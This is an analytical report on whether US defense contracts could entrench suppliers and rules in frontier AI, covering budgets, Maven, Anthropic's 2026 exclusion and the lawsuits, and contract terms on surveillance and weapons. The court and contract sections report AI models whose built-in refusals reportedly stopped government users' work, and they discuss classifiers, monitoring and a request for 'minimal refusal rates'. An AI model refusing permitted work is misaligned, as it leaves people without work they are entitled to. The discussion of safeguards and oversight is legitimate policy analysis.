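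Little of the AI money would go to the companies that make frontier models. The $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" and would be spread over several years. DefenseScoop describes a $29.5 billion plan for this arsenal in fiscal 2027, which would pay for supercomputers and secure data centers. Another $6.8 billion of the AI request is for integrating commercial models with the department's own. Even if Anthropic received all of that $6.8 billion in one year, it would add about 10 percent to the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

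The surge would affect drone makers far more. The Pentagon asked for about $75 billion for drones, autonomous systems and defenses against drones, up from $16.5 billion the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Armed forces are the main customers for attack drones, so orders that large could well determine which designs and suppliers survive. But drone navigation software is a different product from a frontier model, and money for one does not necessarily help the other.

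Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the money. In June, senators who oversee defense spending were already doubtful about another reconciliation bill (Novelly 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). The Pentagon said that if the bill failed, it would consider cutting expensive older weapons to protect drone spending (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

The Senate Appropriations Committee's own bill, a draft from November 2026, puts some of the drone money into the regular budget. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. With the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted, but still almost 18 times its 2026 budget.

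Even approved money can take a long time to reach companies. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half the money from it. The committee argues that companies need steady annual budgets before they will invest in new capacity.

### What the war on Iran changed

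The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has mainly influenced the parts of the budget that pay for weapons. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its request would address shortfalls the war had revealed, including low stocks. The Senate bill has $47.2 billion for additional munitions, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. Officials also raised the possibility of a separate bill for operations in the Middle East.

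The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Unlike a missile, a model doesn't have to be replaced after each use, so the same one can analyze thousands of targets. Heavy use in war requires more computing power, but it need not produce the repeat orders that helped aircraft plants and chip makers cut their costs.

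### Private money is much larger

AI companies also have far more private capital than the military has offered them. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, more than twice the Pentagon's entire AI request. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. At that rate, the full $200 million from the Pentagon would pay for about five days.

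### Buyers outside the United States

Other countries are unlikely to change this picture much. China has made military AI a national priority and uses it in intelligence analysis and drone operations, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. China does not publish what it spends. Chinese military researchers have reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems, so an army can benefit from a frontier model without its maker's cooperation. France's defense ministry has a framework agreement with the French model maker Mistral, which is much smaller than its American rivals, so a military customer could matter more to it. Ukraine's best-known use of military AI is in cheap drones, which it needs in huge numbers, and its experience has influenced American plans for drones more than for frontier models.

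### Influence without volume

The Pentagon's orders for frontier AI are too small to tip the market in the way Arthur's model describes. Civilian customers pay for most of the development, and the military is adopting models that first succeeded commercially. The government data centers could be an exception if Congress funds them, since publicly owned computing capacity might last many years, as the wartime rubber plants did.

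The Pentagon has more influence through the terms it sets, the access it controls and the effect of its decisions on other customers than through how much it buys. Defense work accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars, but Rao warned in the court filing that the government's actions against Anthropic could cost the company "multiple billions" in 2026, because other customers might also leave. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus also warns that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

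Anthropic was suing the government and had a legal duty to tell investors about risks, so these warnings may exaggerate the likely loss. Its revenue still grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, while the dispute was in court. Pentagon approval is probably more valuable to a startup such as Reflection, much as small Air Force contracts helped unknown companies raise venture capital. Anthropic could afford to give up a $200 million agreement over its terms, but a company with few other customers would find that much harder.

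## Could defense contracts fix how AI systems are built and deployed?

The Pentagon buys too little frontier AI to steer the market through volume alone, but it needs AI to work in places where most customers never use it, such as networks that carry secret intelligence. Contracts for those places could affect four layers of an AI system, and fixing one layer would leave the others open to change.

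| Layer | What it includes | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Design, training and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training | Versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government use |
| Hardware | Chips and data centers | The proposed "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centers |
| Deployment | Where the model runs and who controls that copy | A vendor's cloud or an isolated government network |
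| Integration | Software that connects models to data and other tools | Palantir's Maven Smart System |

### What classified networks require

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, and the vendor can swap in a newer version overnight. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the model has to run on approved machines inside them, and someone has to bring in each update.

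The Defense Department grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data. "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

Software also needs an "authority to operate", which officials grant after a security review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the process from first call for proposals to this approval "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In his AI strategy for the Department of War (January 2026), Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Updating an approved product should be quicker than approving a new one, but the department would still have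 to move much faster to meet that target.

Even approved models can be less useful than the public versions. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official who pays for Claude at home says they get as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The department's GenAI.mil platform had no API, the interface that lets other software call a model, and the official could not build agents on it or use it inside email. The department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the official presumably meant that they could not build more capable ones.

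Training on secret data is harder still. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot use commercial data centers for it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Do military requirements change everyone's models?

There is little sign that defense contracts fix how AI systems are built and deployed. Under the 30-day target, a company designs and releases a model for the public, and the military then adapts it. The light-water reactor moved in the opposite direction, from submarines to power stations. Stanley describes the department as "a commercial-first organization" that will customize commercial models with its own data. This customization changes only the department's copy.

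Rapid turnover among the leading AI companies also makes it hard for any military preference to last. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". A design that suited the military but fell behind commercially would soon lose its military customers too.

One requirement in Hegseth's strategy could affect training. It makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for purchases and rules out models with ideological "tuning". A company could comply by making a separate government version, or by changing the model that everyone uses if keeping two versions cost too much. Defense sales are such a small part of the big laboratories' revenue that most would have little reason to change their main product for this requirement alone.

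The model layer therefore fails the four-part test at the second condition, because civilian customers and the laboratories' own research, rather than military demand, determine how models are designed.

### Chips and data centers

The military's special hardware need is security. It wants data centers it can trust with secrets, and small, portable ones for use near the fighting, but it has not asked for a different kind of AI chip. Hegseth's strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are already investing.

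Mazol said the AI Arsenal's data centers would be "government-owned, contractor-operated", like the wartime rubber plants. An AI company that ran one with its own software could become as hard to replace as the rubber companies were. However, Congress had not funded the plan when Mazol spoke in September. The data centers' chips would also need replacing within years, though the buildings, power supply and security approvals would last longer.

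Hardware fails the second condition as well. AI companies buy far more computing power than the Pentagon does, and they would choose much the same chips if the Pentagon weren't buying any.

### Models the buyer can keep

After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael recalled in Fortune (2026) that it made him worry about what would happen if the software "went down" or refused a request during the next operation.

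An open-weight model would remove part of this risk. Its maker publishes the weights, so the buyer can keep a copy that the maker cannot take back, run it on any suitable machine and retrain it. When the department signed its classified-network agreements with companies including Nvidia and the startup Reflection in May 2026, Michael described open source as "a new effort" for the department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open source improves safety and security, according to TechSpot. Nvidia backs Reflection and sells the chips that such models run on.

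Reflection had not yet released a frontier model when it signed (Axios, *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, 2026). Its first, Beam, came out five months later. The company's chief executive said that "the only way to own intelligence" is for it to be open (Constantin, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Reflection also had support from outside the Pentagon. It had billion-dollar agreements for computing power, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). It was also working on a "sovereign AI cloud" with South Korea, and the US Energy Department planned to customize its models for 17 national laboratories. Governments more broadly therefore want models they can keep, and this demand would probably exist without the armed forces.

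Classified work does not require open weights either, since Claude is proprietary. A stored copy of an open model does not improve, so the department would need a steady supply of new open models to meet Hegseth's 30-day target.

Proprietary clouds and isolated networks are both workable ways to deploy AI systems, and the military now uses both. This could require vendors to maintain a separate government version for many years. But civilian customers can keep using the ordinary cloud version, so the military's choice has not determined theirs.

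### What Maven does

The military has the most influence over integration. Its main system for connecting AI to battlefield data is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started that project in 2017 to use AI on drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of Maven. The system puts information from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Stanley said this used to take eight or nine systems, and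 people had to move data between them by hand.

Language models connect through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which lets staff ask questions about documents, set up assistants and build small tools without writing code. Palantir's commercial customers can choose among many models in AIP, but for a long time only Claude was available on the classified networks.

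Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, who linked the growth to the war with Iran. But CSIS reports that Maven had passed 20,000 users in May 2025, so its user base had already grown about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January. The war brought in more people but did not clearly speed up the growth rate.

The contracts have grown too. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract by $795 million, to about $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, 2025). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. In August he told defense agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, with up to $243.9 million to spend by March 2027 without competitive bidding (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

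NATO members also use Maven, and on 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year access contract worth about $300 million, according to Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*. If allies find it easier to share intelligence on the same system, each new user makes Maven more useful to the others, as in Arthur's model of increasing returns.

### Is data the real dependency?

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that the dispute over Claude drew attention to the Pentagon's much older dependence on private companies. In their account, government planners dictated terms to industry during the Second World War, but from the late 1970s the Pentagon outsourced more and more of its technical work and lost the ability to build and maintain systems itself. This did not save money as expected, because the defense industry merged into a few dominant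 firms.

Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest stage of this. Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The military therefore has limited control over the models, algorithms and data flows behind its decisions. Toh and Mullins consider the data systems especially important, because models learn from them and use them to produce intelligence. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee these systems, and accept that this would be expensive and inefficient at first. They do not oppose all purchases of commercial technology.

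The Pentagon kept the Maven platform when it replaced Claude, which supports their emphasis on data and integration. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported in March that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. By September, Michael said, all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models.

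*The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* (Kamien, 2026) explains why the platform may be harder to replace. Software like Maven needs an ontology, a set of definitions for how pieces of data relate. These definitions let the software link a radar track, a satellite photo and an intercepted message to the same ship. They also contain judgments, such as which troop movements count as a warning of attack. If a vendor's engineers made those judgments with one enemy in mind, the software might miss a different enemy's preparations for war. An experienced analyst might see the danger, but if the definitions are proprietary, the analyst can't show a commander where the software went wrong.

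Hegseth's strategy requires AI systems to have modular interfaces, so that another company can connect its products without the main contractor's help. Kamien thinks this is necessary but not enough, because a vendor can still control what the data categories mean even when two systems exchange data perfectly. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells intelligence software to governments, but he is right to distinguish between connecting systems and defining their categories.

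Ryan McLean, who led the Maven program as it spread to the combatant commands, is less worried about Palantir. He writes for the Modern War Institute that other companies can supply ontologies too. One of them, Technergetics, has built government-owned versions that already run on military networks. The Pentagon also has a contract to connect outside products to its own data environment. McLean mainly objects that the government scatters its technical standards across separate databases, often as PDFs that software cannot read directly.

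### The case for renting

The Pentagon had no good system of its own to give up for Maven. In 2018 it described its information systems as "disjointed and stovepiped", according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Stanley says Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. He prefers licensing software to owning it because the vendor then handles development and keeps improving the product.

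Some evidence also suggests that Maven works well. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using it matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison is with twenty-year-old methods. The results do not show that Maven is better than a modern rival or a government-owned system would be.

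Rapid turnover among AI models protects users from being locked in to any one model, but it may strengthen Maven's position. Users who have to change models every few months have more reason to keep their screens, data connections and workflows the same. Palantir says its software works with any company's model, which would make it easier to switch model makers without making Palantir itself easier to replace.

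Maven comes closer to passing the four-part test than the other layers, but only within the military. At least some of its functions have workable alternatives, and military demand clearly made it the standard. The third condition is impossible to judge while the armed forces are still buying. Switching costs are probably high, since a replacement would need to reconnect hundreds of data sources and retrain 100,000 people, but nobody has tried to switch. According to HigherGov, officials gave Palantir a small Maven order without competition in January 2026 because they believed only one company could supply it. This is weak evidence that rivals couldn't replace Maven, since only Palantir can license Palantir's software.

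Some military buyers still look outside the commercial market. In May 2026 Palantir challenged the Defense Intelligence Agency for refusing to consider a commercial product when modernizing its data analysis, according to Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which hears such disputes, dismissed a Palantir protest against the agency, probably the same one, according to *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026).

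## Could defense contracts fix which companies supply frontier AI?

Nobody has tried to replace Maven, but in 2026 the Pentagon replaced the model that ran inside it. At the start of the year, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks. By mid-October, according to Palantir, the military no longer used it. The switch is close to a natural experiment because the Pentagon gave up Claude over a dispute about contract terms, not because it had found a cheaper or better model. The time and trouble it took are a rough measure of how entrenched Claude was.

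### From only supplier to forbidden supplier

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest chronology of the defense department's dealings with Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

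Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. He threatened otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all defense work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The department would have had little reason to make the second threat if it could easily have replaced Claude.

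On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, according to Scientific American.

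Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning the Pentagon's Emil Michael sent the company new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and the next day the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

### How long did the switch take?

The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after the ban. Michael told CBS News that the department used Claude to summarize documents and improve logistics, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), published on 17 March, reports Cameron Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the department's Anthropic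 products. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

On 10 September, 195 days after the ban, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. The department had missed both Trump's six-month limit and its own 180-day deadline, but for only the last tenth of the work. A court had suspended parts of the ban in late March, which may have made the move less urgent.

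The date when Maven stopped using Claude is harder to establish, but it was probably between seven weeks and four and a half months after the ban. Stanley's estimate makes a switch before mid-April unlikely. Michael said in September that Maven's work had moved "months ago", which suggests mid-July at the latest. The June report of continued testing covered classified systems in general, so Maven may have switched before or after it.

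*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the switch sound easy, since Palantir advertises that its software works with any company's model and Michael had led the talks with Anthropic.

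Sankar's claim may also be too broad. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around April. Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. Palantir is in a good position to know which models run in Maven, but less so to know which ones the NSA uses.

### Is the Pentagon tied to one model or to a few companies?

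The switch suggests that the department is only weakly locked in to any single model. It moved most of its classified work in under seven months, during a war, whereas IPv6 took about thirty years to reach half of Google's users.

The way the military installs models helps explain the speed of the switch. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and a new version replaces the old one completely. Cloud companies and the department test each new version before anyone can use it. They would have had to do much of this testing for the next Claude too, so the extra work of moving to a rival was mostly in the prompts and workflows that contractors had built around Claude, such as the parts of Maven that Palantir had to rebuild.

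The military also seems to have lost little in quality. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He was comparing new models with ones the department was phasing out, so his remarks don't reliably show which company makes the best model. But a buyer can switch suppliers as long as the replacement is good enough.

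The switch still disrupted business. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that the ban had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defense work. Outside defense, one Anthropic partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

A larger problem with the experiment is that a presidential order forced the switch, so the government did not weigh these costs as an ordinary buyer would. The episode shows that the Pentagon could bear them when it badly wanted to switch, but it might have kept Claude for years if the only reason to leave had been a slightly better rival.

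The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, Google and xAI. It now depends less on any one of them than it did on Anthropic, but all three came from the small group of companies that, along with Anthropic, had signed agreements with the department in July 2025.

Anthropic's place on the classified networks fails the four-part test for lock-in, because it ended while the military was still buying. The companies as a group fail the test's second condition, because private investors and civilian customers had already made them large enough to build frontier models, and the Pentagon would probably have turned to most of them without the 2025 agreements.

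### What a newcomer needs

The switching time applies to companies that already had agreements with the department. An outsider might need much longer. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 it also received approval to handle sensitive unclassified data. An authority to operate can take just as long to get as the clearance, though a company can presumably do some of the work for it while waiting for the clearance.

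Integrators and cloud companies can make it easier for startups to enter the market. Anthropic supplied its model to the department or a main contractor, and others put it into service. A startup that does the same doesn't have to build a secure data center or hire a large sales staff, but it needs an integrator willing to include its model and a cloud company willing to host it. Google sells both cloud services and its own models, so a startup could end up depending on a competitor. New owners of the wartime rubber plants might have faced the same problem.

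The testing also has to be repeated for each new model. A large company can spread the cost over many sales, while a small one may have only a few government users. If the Pentagon insists on the newest models, as Hegseth's strategy requires, small companies face this disadvantage again with every release.

The department signed an agreement with Reflection before the startup had released a model, so it can move quickly when it wants a new supplier. But getting a model into regular use on a secret network is much harder than signing an agreement, and Reflection still needed to raise billions of dollars for computing power. As with jet engines, the cost of development probably limits the number of suppliers more than military rules do.

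### Two laws, two verdicts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Parloff explains on the legal site Lawfare. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the second law.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
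| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |
| What came next | Observers expected the government to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no evidence that the company could access a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

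Lin concluded that officials violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw a real security risk. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft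 Henderson dissented.

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin found that nobody at Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, while the majority also worried about refusals that come from the model's training and need no action by the company. However, the only refusals Lin discusses, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, and Lin found that its monitoring system could not block a request.

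Neither case is over. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

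In the California case, the government was likely to contest the August judgment, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government had already appealed Lin's March order, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Even if Anthropic won its cases completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude, because, as Lin stressed, it may choose any vendor. The cases matter more to contractors that want to use Claude in military work, and to other AI companies that might refuse the Pentagon's terms.

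### Did exclusion hurt Anthropic?

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. Some military contractors were cutting ties by early March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The investor Alexander Harstrick said ten defense startups backed by his firm had stopped relying on Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Amodei said companies could still use Claude for projects unrelated to the Pentagon, the German broadcaster DW reported, but Hegseth had said the opposite in his original post.

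Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent. Reuters reported that by September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Those losses are hard to see in its overall results because revenue was still growing quickly, so they may be sales that Anthropic expected but did not make.

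The government argued that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had not suffered lasting harm. Lin answered that her March order had protected the company by restoring the earlier situation. The order did so only partly, because the second designation stayed in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation in April, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

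From late March, Anthropic was shut out of much defense work but protected from Hegseth's wider boycott. Its growth in those months is good evidence that a company of its size can lose the Pentagon as a customer without much damage. It provides little evidence of what the boycott would have done. Hegseth's post, read literally, would apply to SpaceX, which supplies the military and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Losing suppliers like that could do far more harm than losing a $200 million agreement.

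### Does the designation deter other companies?

It has not discouraged large companies from selling to the Pentagon, since eight had agreed to work on the Pentagon's classified networks by May. It also did not stop every attempt to negotiate. OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its deal after heavy criticism of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Pentagon did not designate the company.

The designation is more likely to deter companies from refusing a demand outright or criticizing the Pentagon in public. The contractors' associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing AI's risks.

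The D.C. Circuit's decision may have increased these fears. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Anthropic argued similarly when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both have an interest in the outcome, but their concern is reasonable. All the major AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's worry about built-in restrictions could apply to any of them.

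This kind of deterrence is hard to measure because a company that gives in quietly leaves no public dispute to study. Small companies are probably the most exposed, since they cannot easily pay for months of litigation. If the designation survives on appeal, it may affect what kind of company supplies the Pentagon more than which particular companies do, because companies unwilling to accept the Pentagon's terms would have good reason not to bid.

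## Could defense contracts fix the safety rules for frontier AI?

Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks in a contract dispute that grew out of Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. In it, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department of War contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, without limits set by the vendor.

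Vendors limit the use of their models mainly by publishing usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do, and by building safeguards into the product. A company can train its model to refuse some requests, or run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement law specialist Tillipman (2026) argues that this wording can reasonably be read to cover the built-in safeguards as well as the written policies.

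Hegseth's stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

### Similar limits, different contracts

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI added a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The companies differed over how to write these limits into a contract. The table compares the terms Anthropic reportedly sought with those in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

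| | Terms Anthropic sought | Terms OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | Explicit ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | Explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
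| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic would keep the power to enforce them | The government, by applying the law and its own policies |
| What can block a request | Refusals trained into the model | Trained refusals and software that OpenAI runs |

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. If department policy doesn't require human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't either. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its policies. But in the wording OpenAI published, only one Pentagon directive is dated. Tillipman argues that outsiders can't judge how well this protection works without seeing the full agreement.

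The surveillance terms changed within days. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, OpenAI's Boaz Barak could not point to a clause that banned bulk collection and analysis of data. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that covers deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It also said the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change after a public backlash but had not yet signed it.

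In the new wording, Tillipman worries most about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to find everyone who met a foreign official, and the answer includes Americans. The government could say it was investigating the official and that the information about Americans was incidental. The contract might not count that as surveillance, even though it would make little difference to the Americans involved.

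### Who could stop a forbidden use?

When the government uses a model, it decides whether that use is lawful, and a vendor that disagrees can usually object only afterwards. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company normally has to keep working during a dispute and may receive money once it is resolved. The July 2025 deals were other transaction agreements, which fall outside the law that governs those disputes, so the companies have only the remedies they negotiated.

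OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman replies that by then the forbidden use would already have happened. Ending the contract may also not be possible. She cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the war with Iran, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until a replacement was ready.

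OpenAI can enforce the limits more immediately through its software. The company runs the model in the cloud, controls the classifiers and other safeguards around it (its "safety stack"), and has staff with security clearances involved. Tillipman and Transformer both consider this stronger protection than the contract's wording. By contrast, Anthropic's monitoring system for Claude Gov could not block a request.

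OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because the models would have to run on the weapon itself. This argument rules out a drone that carries its own copy of ChatGPT, but it is weaker for a model in a data center that sends targets to a drone by radio, so the classifiers would still matter.

Classifiers have limits too. They can detect a request for a list of names more easily than what the list is for. It is also unclear what happens if they block something the contract allows. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees he hoped the company's models would be good enough that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the safeguards depend partly on the government's willingness to tolerate them.

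### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in a version of the contract labeled P00003, among papers The Intercept obtained. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

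An OpenAI spokesperson said the released document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now also says the document was a draft. The request is therefore well established, but the public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

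There are legitimate reasons for the request. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team, and Claude's restrictions had already stopped some government users from doing their work. But a refusal rate counts foolish and sensible refusals alike, so a vendor could meet a target by removing either kind.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received from Google and xAI. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept had not yet received their contracts for classified networks.

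### How military terms could spread

The simplest way for military terms to spread is by copying. Hegseth's order covers all of the department's AI contracts, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every other AI company. Once officials and company lawyers have agreed on a clause, reusing it is quicker than negotiating a new one. The department can also send instructions to all its buyers at once. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that its contracting policy office did so in October to address President Trump's demand that AI be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

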